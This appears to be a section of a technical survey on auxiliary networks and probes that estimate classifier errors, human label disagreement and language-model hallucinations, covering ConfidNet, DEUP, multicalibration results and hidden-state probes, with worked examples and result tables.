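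For the retinal images, the doctors may have had little extra information. A follow-up study, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), describes the doctors as grading the photograph itself and doesn't mention a medical history. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a related Google collection in which doctors worked with full-resolution images, and some graded three photographs of an eye together. The images in the disagreement study measured 587 by 587 pixels, but Krause and colleagues found that resolutions above about 450 by 450 hardly improved their own classifier.

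The proof is also about the average level of the estimates, not their ranking. If the classifier overestimated disagreement by the same amount for every image, its AUROC would not change.

Two of the study's experiments suggest that this bias is not the main reason for the direct method's advantage. One used artificial data in which the label probabilities depended only on the model's input, so the bias was zero. Direct prediction still had an AUROC of 94.2 with two labels per example, compared with 91.4 for the classifier. With three labels, the values were 99.0 and 97.8. With few labels, disagreement may be easier to learn than a full distribution over classes. In the other experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained the direct predictor for the retinal images on soft targets instead of 0/1 targets. This should also avoid the bias, but the AUROC was only 76.3, about the same as for the best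 classifier.

### Results on graded and adjudicated images

Raghu and colleagues report proportions for their data but not totals. Among training images with at least three grades, more than half had some disagreement, and a quarter had grades at least two steps apart. For scale, Krause and colleagues had more than 1.6 million training images from 238,610 people, plus 3,737 adjudicated images for tuning and 1,958 for validation.

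In adjudication, several doctors grade an image separately and then discuss it until they agree on one grade. The adjudicated test set in the disagreement study also had about 20 individual grades per image, mostly from specialists. The study could therefore test whether a high score indicates that the typical doctor's grade differs from the adjudicated grade, which is more useful than testing only whether the score predicts disagreement.

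| What the score had to predict | Best classifier-based score | Best direct predictor |
|---|---|---|
| High variance of the grades | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Disagreement between doctors | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Majority grade differs from adjudicated grade | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| The same, where the majority found no disease | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Majority and adjudicators differ on the need for a specialist | 85.5 | 86.2 |

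These are AUROC values from the 2018 version; the final version gives the classifier 76.6 instead of 76.0. The direct predictor scored higher on every task, usually by two to four points. On the adjudicated images, its lead was largest where most doctors had found no disease, which matters because a missed case is the most serious kind of mistake.

A further test ranked the adjudicated images by how far the individual grades were from the adjudicated one. The rank correlation with this ordering was 0.68 for the direct predictor and 0.66 for the best classifier-based score. Rankings computed from the adjudicated grade and the grades of four randomly chosen doctors reached 0.64, and those using five doctors reached 0.68. The direct predictor was therefore about as informative as five doctors, even though it did not have the adjudicated grade.

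### Disagreement and the classifier's errors

The second network's target comes entirely from the doctors' grades, although Gawlikowski and colleagues describe the network as predicting the uncertainty of the first network's predictions. The first network supplies the feature vectors, but its predictions are not used. If it misclassifies a photograph on which every doctor agrees, the target is still 0. The score therefore estimates data uncertainty, and it detects the classifier's errors only to the extent that they occur on images that doctors find difficult.

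In the 2019 follow-up, Raghu and colleagues trained two separate networks, one to predict disagreement between doctors and one to predict whether the classifier's output would match the doctors' grades. The latter target is close to that of ConfidNet, an auxiliary network that predicts a classifier's errors. They ranked images by the difference between the two predictions to decide which to leave to the classifier. The classifier made no errors on the top 44% of images, compared with the top 35% when they ranked images by the classifier's own output variance.

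Human disagreement also depends on more than the image. Krause and colleagues reviewed 193 cases in which the majority of three ophthalmologists differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and image artifacts (20%). Discussion could correct many of these mistakes, so the images were not hopelessly ambiguous. Still, disagreement is closer to data uncertainty than to model uncertainty. *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019) applied the same formula for U to images that people had rated for emotion, and found that U had a correlation of 0.30 with estimated data uncertainty and −0.03 with estimated model uncertainty.

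Newer results show that classifiers can be right on most of the images that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) used CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from about 50 people to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On 5,044 images, people disagreed but eight classifiers all gave the same answer, which was wrong only 8 times. However, a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement, and one dissenter among 51 people gives a U of only 0.04. On a set of facial expressions, where people disagreed more strongly, most of the classifiers were wrong on 600 of the 2,571 disputed images.

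Disagreement between experts can help detect a model's errors when many of them come from ambiguous inputs. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) trained one ensemble on ordinary labels to estimate model uncertainty and fine-tuned a second on experts' votes to estimate data uncertainty. On images of blood tests, the sum of the two estimates detected errors with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.900 when the first ensemble supplied both estimates and 0.889 for a single network's confidence. On medical questions, where only two experts had voted, the same three methods scored 0.732, 0.709 and 0.693.

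### The cost of labels

Direct prediction requires several labels for each training example. *Venire* (2024) points out that it does not require the annotators' identities, whereas models of individual annotators usually require them but can learn from one label per example. The two approaches can perform similarly. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the predictions of a network trained directly on disagreement about texts had a correlation of 0.47 with the true disagreement, similar to the results of two models that predicted each annotator's label.

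Two labels per image can be enough to train a network to predict how much annotators disagree. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, collected 2,394 skin images on which two to five annotators, usually two, had outlined a lesion. Their network predicted the overlap between outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.108, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the overlap.

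The skill of the experts can matter more than their number. When Khalin and colleagues estimated uncertainty directly from experts' votes on blood tests, the estimate from all six experts was almost twice as good as the estimate from one average expert. But the most accurate expert alone was nearly as good as all six, and the best three were slightly better than the full group.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training the classifier itself on the full distribution of votes so that its output tracks human disagreement. This is the approach that did worse than direct prediction on the retinal images. It needs the same kind of data as direct prediction, and it is an internal method rather than an external score.

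### Unfamiliar inputs

The retinal predictor was trained only on photographs that doctors had graded, so it had no training targets for images of other parts of the body or of diseases missing from the training data. Doctors might all agree about such an image, in which case even a perfect prediction of disagreement would be low. The adjudicated test did not examine this problem, because it mainly changed who graded the images and how carefully.

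Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested both abilities on facial expressions. They trained a network on the distribution of ten people's votes for each image. Its uncertainty score identified faces with high disagreement with an AUROC of 0.910, but separated normal images from images altered by noise, blur and other corruptions with an AUROC of only 0.526, close to chance. The model uncertainty of a five-network ensemble reached only 0.599 on the second task, which suggests that the corruptions were hard to detect in general and that training on votes explains only part of the poor result.

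A disagreement score can also fail on new data when the classifier still works. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) estimated disagreement about online comments from the spread of a model's scores for several attributes of each comment. On comments from another platform, which people had labelled for hate speech instead of toxicity, the classifier still had an AUROC of 0.81, but the disagreement score's AUROC dropped to 0.52. The paper attributes the drop to the change in what people were judging. Using a disagreement score for a new labelling question would therefore require several new labels per example, at least to test the score.

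## ConfidNet: a second network that predicts the classifier's errors

A second network that detects a classifier's errors, rather than disagreement between doctors, needs a training target that depends on the classifier's output. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) chose the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Their second network, ConfidNet, learns to predict this probability and needs only the usual single label per image.

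### The true class probability

When the classifier is right, the predicted class is the true class, so the true class probability equals the softmax confidence. The true class probability is lower than the softmax confidence if the classifier is wrong. Suppose the second class is the true one for both inputs from the earlier example.

| | Class probabilities | Softmax confidence | True class probability |
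|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Input B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both predictions are wrong, but A has the higher softmax confidence, so it looks safer. The true class probability is low for both, especially for A.

A true class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is right, since no other class can have as much. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees that the prediction is wrong, since some other class must have more than 1/K. Both inputs fall below this limit, which is 1/3 for three classes. Between the two limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first class is true, the prediction is right and the target is 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.52, 0.48 and 0 and the second class is true, the prediction is wrong but the target is higher, at 0.48. Corbière and colleagues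 found very few such overlaps on CIFAR-10.

No second network can fully reproduce the target's clean separation, because the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use. A network trained with squared error minimizes that error by outputting the average target over all inputs it cannot distinguish. Suppose that 50% of the inputs it cannot distinguish from B belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 20% to the third. The best output for all of these inputs is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.38, whether the classifier is right or wrong.

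In this case the class probabilities match the real frequencies, so the softmax output alone is enough to calculate 0.38. A second network can add information only where the probabilities and frequencies differ.

### How ConfidNet is trained

ConfidNet passes the classifier's feature vector h through five fully connected layers. A sigmoid turns the output into a number between 0 and 1, where a low number means high uncertainty. The training loss is the squared difference between this number and the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, averaged over the training images.

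Training has two phases. In the first, the classifier stays frozen and only ConfidNet's layers change. In the second, ConfidNet gets a copy of the classifier's hidden layers (its encoder), and training adjusts this copy too. Corbière and colleagues lower the learning rate and switch off dropout in this phase so that the copy stays close to the original. The original classifier never changes, so ConfidNet's output remains an external score.

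After the second phase, the score takes more computation because each input must pass through two full networks. An ensemble of two classifiers would take about as much. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the study, reports that ConfidNet detected errors better than such an ensemble.

### Results against softmax confidence

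Besides AUROC, the study uses AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged predictions that are errors, averaged over thresholds. A random ranking has an AUPR about equal to the classifier's error rate, so AUPR values for classifiers with different accuracies are not comparable. The table gives both measures, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

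| Data and classifier | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, softmax | AUPR, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.28 | 97.89 | 47.25 | 59.72 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.49 | 98.72 | 36.08 | 45.45 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 92.93 | 93.15 | 46.20 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.18 | 92.05 | 48.37 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.85 | 87.17 | 71.30 | 73.55 |

ConfidNet beat softmax confidence in every row, but the AUROC gains were small, between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The AUPR gains were larger, especially on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ConfidNet still accepted 45% of the errors, compared with 49% for softmax confidence.

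The 2020 study's results include exceptions to its claim that ConfidNet outperformed the other methods in every setting. On MNIST with the convolutional classifier, Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower FPR95 than ConfidNet (5.03% against 5.32%). On CIFAR-100, dropout also had a lower error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over thresholds.

The separate encoder, used in the second phase, contributes more of the gain on some datasets than on others. On MNIST with the convolutional classifier, ConfidNet reached an AUPR of 44.54 after the first phase and 45.45 after the second, so nearly all the improvement over softmax confidence came from the first phase. On CIFAR-100, the first phase only matched softmax confidence, at 71.30, and the whole gain came from the second. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-100, the first phase did help, with AUPR rising from 71.99 for softmax confidence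 to 72.68 after the first phase and 73.68 after the second.

Corbière and colleagues also tried training ConfidNet to predict directly whether the classifier was right, which lowered the AUPR on CIFAR-10 from 49.94 to 47.95. Training it only to rank right answers above wrong ones lowered the AUPR to 44.04. They suggest that the true class probability helps because it grades each prediction more finely than a right-or-wrong label. Two correct predictions with true class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 would get the same label, although the first was nearly a mistake.

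Another variant divides the true class probability by softmax confidence. The ratio is 1 for every right answer and below 1 for every wrong one, so the two groups no longer overlap. For A and B it would be 0.08 and 0.6. The ratio also removes the differences among right answers, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 48.78, again below 49.94. It did better on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which every pixel is a training example, with 51.35 against 50.51. This fits the idea that the differences among right answers matter most when errors are scarce.

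ConfidNet can learn its target only from labelled images, and what it learns may not carry over to other kinds of images. Corbière and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted a pixel-labelling network from labelled video-game street scenes to unlabelled real ones. They retrained the network on its own predictions for the real scenes, keeping only the predictions that ConfidNet rated as reliable. The retrained network's regions overlapped the true ones by 47.6% on average. The overlap rose to 49.0% when they added a training term that encouraged ConfidNet to produce similar outputs for both kinds of scene.

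### The shortage of errors

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its training images, so ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, warn that auxiliary networks of this kind may fail altogether when training accuracy is high, because there may be no misclassified training images. Corbière and colleagues say the number of available errors limits their method, and suggest creating more artificially, for instance by heavily distorting the training images.

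The classifier makes more mistakes on images it has not seen, so Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the images. On MNIST, the AUPR fell from 59.72 to 38.22 for the classifier with one hidden layer and from 45.45 to 31.90 for the convolutional one. On SVHN it fell from 48.64 to 43.15. All three results are worse than those of softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10 the AUPR fell only from 53.72 to 53.01, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 73.55 to 73.82, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

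The number of errors in each set helps explain this. The MNIST classifiers were right on more than 97% of both training and held-out digits, so the 6,000 held-out digits contain fewer than 180 errors, while the other 54,000 can contain several times as many. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of the held-out ones. It therefore made about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and 1,700 on 5,000 held-out images, so switching to the held-out set gives ConfidNet only slightly fewer errors to learn from. A larger held-out set would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

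Another remedy is to give the rare errors more weight. Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, keep ConfidNet's target, expressed as an uncertainty u (1 minus the true class probability), but multiply the squared error for each image by

(1 − s)^γ

Here s is the share of training images whose uncertainty u is close to that of the image being weighted. If γ is 2 and 90% of the images have nearly the same low uncertainty, each of them gets a weight of 0.01. An image whose value is shared by only 1% gets a weight of 0.98. γ equals 1/(12 × the variance of u), so the correction becomes stronger as the values cluster more tightly. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and γ is 1.

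| AUROC × 100 | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet | Reweighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.23 | 85.60 | 89.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67 | 86.28 | 88.07 |
| SVHN | 93.20 | 93.44 | 93.66 |
| MNIST | 97.13 | 97.83 | 97.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82.93 | 87.99 | 88.36 |

These results are weaker evidence for reweighting than they appear. On CIFAR-100, SVHN and MNIST, the values for softmax confidence and ConfidNet match those in the 2019 ConfidNet paper to the second decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the reweighted version ran on a different classifier, which may explain part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the baselines differ from the published ones, and the reweighted score of 89.09 is lower than the 92.12 that ConfidNet reached in 2019.

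Reweighting had a larger effect at a fixed threshold. When predictions with an uncertainty of 0.5 or more were rejected, it reduced the share of CIFAR-10 errors that were still accepted from 7.72% to 2.01%. But raising all the scores would also lower this share, without ranking the predictions any better. The final training phase updates the classifier together with the uncertainty network, so the reweighted version is no longer a purely external score.

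### Good fit, poor generalisation

A second network can also fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones. Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) found this in *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, where the target was how much a classifier's answer would change if the camera had taken a slightly different picture of the same scene. They call the distribution of these possible answers the Wellington posterior, after the Duke of Wellington's remark about having to guess what lies on the other side of a hill.

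To measure it, they took about 20 frames from a short video, classified each frame and computed the entropy of the predicted classes. The entropy is zero if every frame gets the same class. They divided it by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. An auxiliary network with five hidden layers then predicted this value from the middle frame alone, using the classifier's feature vector, logits or class probabilities.

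On ImageNetVid, a video dataset with 30 object classes, the network that used feature vectors had a squared error of 0.0030 on training videos and 0.0200 on validation videos. With logits, the errors were 0.0047 and 0.0189. On Objectron, a dataset of household object videos, validation errors were about twice the training errors.

Tsuei and colleagues conclude that a network's output on a single image doesn't contain the information needed to predict this entropy, though their test results are slightly more mixed. On Objectron, the best auxiliary network had an average absolute error of 0.040, worse than the 0.032 they got from the entropy of the softmax output. On ImageNetVid, the best one had an error of 0.059, about half the 0.115 for softmax entropy. However, most videos have an entropy of zero. Judging by the study's average entropies, always predicting zero would give errors of about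 0.035 on Objectron and 0.063 on ImageNetVid, if the entropies use natural logarithms. The auxiliary networks were therefore worse than this baseline on Objectron and barely better on ImageNetVid.

This is a reason for caution about auxiliary networks in general, but it does not test ConfidNet directly. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer for all 20 frames has zero entropy and a low true class probability, so the first target can indicate certainty when the second indicates an error.

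### Subtracting data uncertainty

A prediction of the classifier's error mixes data uncertainty with model uncertainty. This doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust an answer, but it is a problem when choosing which images to label next, because labeling inherently ambiguous images usually does little to improve the classifier.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, separate the two by subtraction. They start from the expected loss of a trained model f at an input x, averaged over the labels that x could have. Even a perfect model would have some loss there if the labels vary. Lahlou and colleagues call this unavoidable part the aleatoric (data) uncertainty A(x), and they define model uncertainty as what is left:

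excess risk = expected loss of f at x − A(x)

Input B shows the difference. If the loss is −ln p for the true class and the labels of inputs like B really are split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three classes, the expected loss is 1.03, the entropy of the output. The excess risk is zero because a perfect model would do no better. Now suppose that such inputs always belong to the second class. The expected loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, only slightly higher than before. But a perfect model would have no loss, so all of the 1.20 is excess risk that better training could remove.

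To estimate the expected loss, DEUP runs the trained model on held-out examples, records its loss on each one, and trains a second model to predict these losses from the inputs. It then subtracts an estimate of A(x) from the predicted loss. Lahlou and colleagues advise against training the second model on the original training examples, because the first model has already fitted them and its losses there are too small. Corbière and colleagues did train ConfidNet on the original training examples, and mostly got better results than with held-out ones. Estimates that are too low everywhere do little harm to ConfidNet, which only has to rank predictions, but DEUP needs both of its estimates to be the right size because it subtracts one from the other.

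Estimating A(x) is the difficult part, and Lahlou and colleagues describe three cases. If the labels have no noise, A(x) is zero. If the same input can be measured several times, the variance of the measurements gives an estimate for regression with squared loss. Measurements of 3 and 5, for instance, have a variance of 1 around their mean, which a standard correction for small samples doubles to 2. If neither case applies, they set A(x) to zero, as in some of their own experiments, and use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper bound on model uncertainty. This is reasonable for ranking inputs if data uncertainty is about the same for all of them, but otherwise the score again mixes data uncertainty with model uncertainty, which the subtraction was supposed to prevent.

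For an image classifier with one label per image, only the third option is usually available. Several labels per image would help. If the loss is the squared error summed over the classes, A(x) equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the true frequency of label k. Raghu and colleagues used this formula to measure disagreement between doctors, so a disagreement predictor could in principle supply the term to subtract.

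DEUP can detect systematic mistakes that variance-based measures of model uncertainty, such as ensembles or the delta method, miss. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, the variance of their predictions is close to zero. Their losses on held-out examples are still high, so an error predictor can learn where the mistake occurs, but only if the held-out data include such inputs. In regions that neither the training data nor the held-out data cover, the error predictor has to extrapolate.

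When a model is retrained repeatedly on newly labelled examples, DEUP doesn't need a separate held-out set, because it can measure the model's loss on each new example before adding that example to the training data. Since these losses change with every round of training, Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor additional inputs, such as the density of training data around x and the variance of an ensemble's predictions at x. In their tests, x alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

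### When a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate

ConfidNet and DEUP both assume that a second network can learn something about the first network's errors that the first network's output doesn't already show. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when this is possible. They consider a model that outputs a probability p that a binary label y is 1. With squared loss, (y − p)², the output already implies an estimate of the loss, because the expected loss is p(1 − p) if the label really is 1 with probability p.

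Suppose a population has two equal groups, and the label is 1 for everyone in the first and for 60% of the second. If a model outputs 0.8 for everyone, its own estimate of the loss is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

| | Share with label 1 | Model's output | Model's own loss estimate | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Second group | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28 |
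| Everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model is calibrated over the whole population, because it outputs 0.8 and 80% of the labels are 1. Its estimate of the average loss, 0.16, is also correct. But a second model that can tell the groups apart could predict a loss of 0.04 for one and 0.28 for the other, which is more informative than predicting 0.16 for everyone.

The second model succeeds here because the first fails a stricter test, multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies within every group in a large collection of groups, as well as overall. The groups have to be identifiable, which means that some function from a chosen class can pick them out using the available features. Formally, each function c gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

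|average of (y − p) × c|

over all functions in the class. With c = 1 for everyone, the example gives zero, because the errors of the two groups cancel. With c = 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, it gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2.

The connection between the two tasks comes from a short identity. For squared loss,

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The left side is the difference between the actual loss and the model's own estimate of it. The right side is the difference between the label and the model's probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. A second model that can predict the first difference can therefore also predict the second, which means the probabilities were systematically wrong.

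The theorem expresses this as two inequalities. A loss predictor's advantage is the mean squared error of the model's own estimate of the loss minus that of the loss predictor. For a class of loss predictors, half the largest advantage is at most the multicalibration error, which is at most the square root of the largest advantage in a slightly larger class. The functions c that define this error are the differences between each loss predictor and the model's own estimate, multiplied by 1 − 2p. In the example, the advantage is 0.12², or 0.0144, and the multicalibration error for this class also happens to be 0.0144, so the inequalities are 0.0072 ≤ 0.0144 ≤ 0.12.

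A loss predictor with an advantage can therefore also be used to improve the model. If the model in the example output 1.0 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, its average loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. Its own loss estimates would be 0 and 0.24, both correct, so the second model could not improve on them. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that useful loss prediction is about as hard as finding the groups on which a model is miscalibrated.

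The relationship is uninformative at p = 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero and the squared loss is 0.25 whichever label is correct. A model that outputs 0.5 for every input therefore estimates its loss perfectly, even if every label is 1.

The theorem covers two classes and losses for which the true probability is the best output. ConfidNet's target, the true class probability, is not such a loss, but with two classes the same argument works for it. The classifier's own estimate of the target is p² + (1 − p)², and the actual value minus this estimate is (y − p)(2p − 1). So if ConfidNet predicts the target better than this estimate does, the classifier must be miscalibrated on some group that ConfidNet can identify from the features.

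Reducing the squared error doesn't necessarily improve AUROC, because correcting uniform overconfidence lowers the error without changing the ranking. A better ranking requires differences in accuracy between inputs with the same softmax confidence, like the two groups in the example. When such differences exist, the theorem implies that someone could improve the classifier instead of adding ConfidNet, but a hospital that can't change its classifier may still want ConfidNet's warning.

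Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two tabular datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor, which received the input features and the model's output. They measured calibration within 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and used the worst subgroup's calibration error as the multicalibration error.

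The advantage of all four kinds of loss predictor grew with this error. For the poorly calibrated models (decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger on the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and the small neural networks, which were well calibrated, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. The experiments did not include image classifiers or loss predictors that read a network's hidden layers, as ConfidNet does.

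A loss predictor may also have information that the first model never received. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays, trained on images from many hospitals. One hospital may also have its patients' medical histories. The network could be multicalibrated for every group that the images can identify and still be miscalibrated for patients with a particular history. A simple loss predictor with access to the records could then find errors that cannot be predicted from the image alone.

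## Probes that read a language model's hidden states

Probes apply ConfidNet's approach to language models, usually with a much smaller second network. A language model processes a text as tokens, and each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. One forward pass therefore produces a hidden state for every token at every layer. A probe takes one of these vectors, h, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong. Most probes are linear:

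p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. With h = (2, 1, 0), w = (1, −1, 2) and b = 0, w·h + b is 1 and the estimated probability of an error is 0.73. The hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 entries, so a linear probe for this model has 8,193 parameters and adds almost nothing to the running time.

The language model stays frozen, so the result is an external score. Computing it requires access to the hidden states, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide. A shortage of errors is less of a problem for probes than for ConfidNet, because language models often get factual questions wrong. For instance, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 26% of the TriviaQA questions used in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024).

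### Choosing the layer, the token and the label

The best layer to probe depends on the length of the answer. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers worked better when answers were a few words long, while middle layers were often best for full sentences. They suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a sentence may have little to do with whether the answer as a whole is uncertain.

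A layer that works well on the training data can still fail on other data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the statements, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. An early layer may encode the link between "Paris" and "France" but not the effect of "not" in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probe worked on negated statements too.

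The choice of token determines what the probe can detect. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written an answer, so the score can only reflect how likely it is to answer this question correctly, as with *Grad Detect*. At the last token of the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses a token in between, just before a model fills in a value in a call to a software tool. Its probes, one for each domain, predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99.

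The most direct label for training a probe is whether the model's answer was right, which requires a reference answer for every training question. Another option is to sample many answers to each question and use the share that are right, or how much they disagree, as the label.

### From "I know" to semantic entropy

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The team sampled 30 answers per question, checked each one, and trained an extra output to match the results. If 12 answers are right, the ideal output is 0.4. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) classifies the method as fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the language model itself, P(IK) is a forerunner of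 external probes, not one itself.

Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and gives seven versions of "Paris", two of "Lyon" and one of "Marseille". The semantic entropy is 0.80, whereas ten versions of "Paris" would give zero.

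Sampling ten extra answers per question takes a lot of computation, but a semantic entropy probe requires them only during training. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues stored a hidden state from one ordinary answer and computed the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" groups at the value that made each group as uniform as possible, then trained a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden state. The procedure requires no reference answers.

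The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values came from BioASQ, a set of biology questions, many with yes-or-no answers. Such answers can differ in meaning in only a few ways, so a probe can do well just by recognizing this type of question. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Kossen and colleagues added to each TriviaQA question a passage containing its answer, and the average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

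Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness were about equally good at detecting wrong answers to familiar kinds of questions. Their average AUROC differed by less than 3 points, and which did better depended on the model. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes were better by 2 to 10 points. The difficulty of this test is unclear, because the main text describes training on one dataset and testing on the others, while a figure caption describes the reverse. Computing semantic entropy from sampled answers still worked better than predicting it with a probe.

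Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report a much worse result. Their version of the semantic entropy probe was near chance on HaluBench, a collection of question-answering tasks, while probes trained on correctness reached 0.91. But they list one fixed set of labelled answers for all twelve language models they tested, which suggests that the models did not write those answers. A model's uncertainty about a question can't reveal whether someone else's answer to it is wrong. Even with the model's own answers, a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss any mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

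### Detecting invented names and dates

Most of these experiments use short answers, but a long answer can mix correct statements with invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, in order to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. They asked language models for detailed texts on topics such as biographies and court cases, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for evidence about each entity. An entity without enough evidence counted as hallucinated. They trained the probes for the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 answers written by five models, including some short answers to TriviaQA questions.

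The probe reads each token's hidden state at 95% of the model's depth. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The training loss has one term for every token and another for only the highest-scoring token in each entity, and the weight shifts from the first term to the second during training.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. The adapters change the language model's output, so only the linear probe adds a score without changing that output. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token.

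| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe beat both baselines on all four datasets, but the baselines used no labelled training data, and semantic entropy had to be adapted for long texts. The results were less one-sided for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, where token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92) and semantic entropy was slightly better than the probe on MATH.

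These probes still miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the linear probe for the 70B model caught 65% of the hallucinated ones. In another test, the probe with adapters stopped the model from answering when a token's score was too high. Substantially reducing the share of wrong answers meant losing about half of the correct ones.

Errors in the labels limit both training and testing. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known mistakes into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

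### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a larger auxiliary network for the same task. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built one with about 10 million parameters. It adds about 5% to the running time. Its inputs are the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights, which measure how strongly the language model draws on each of the preceding few tokens. From these, a small transformer estimates whether a particular claim in the answer is false.

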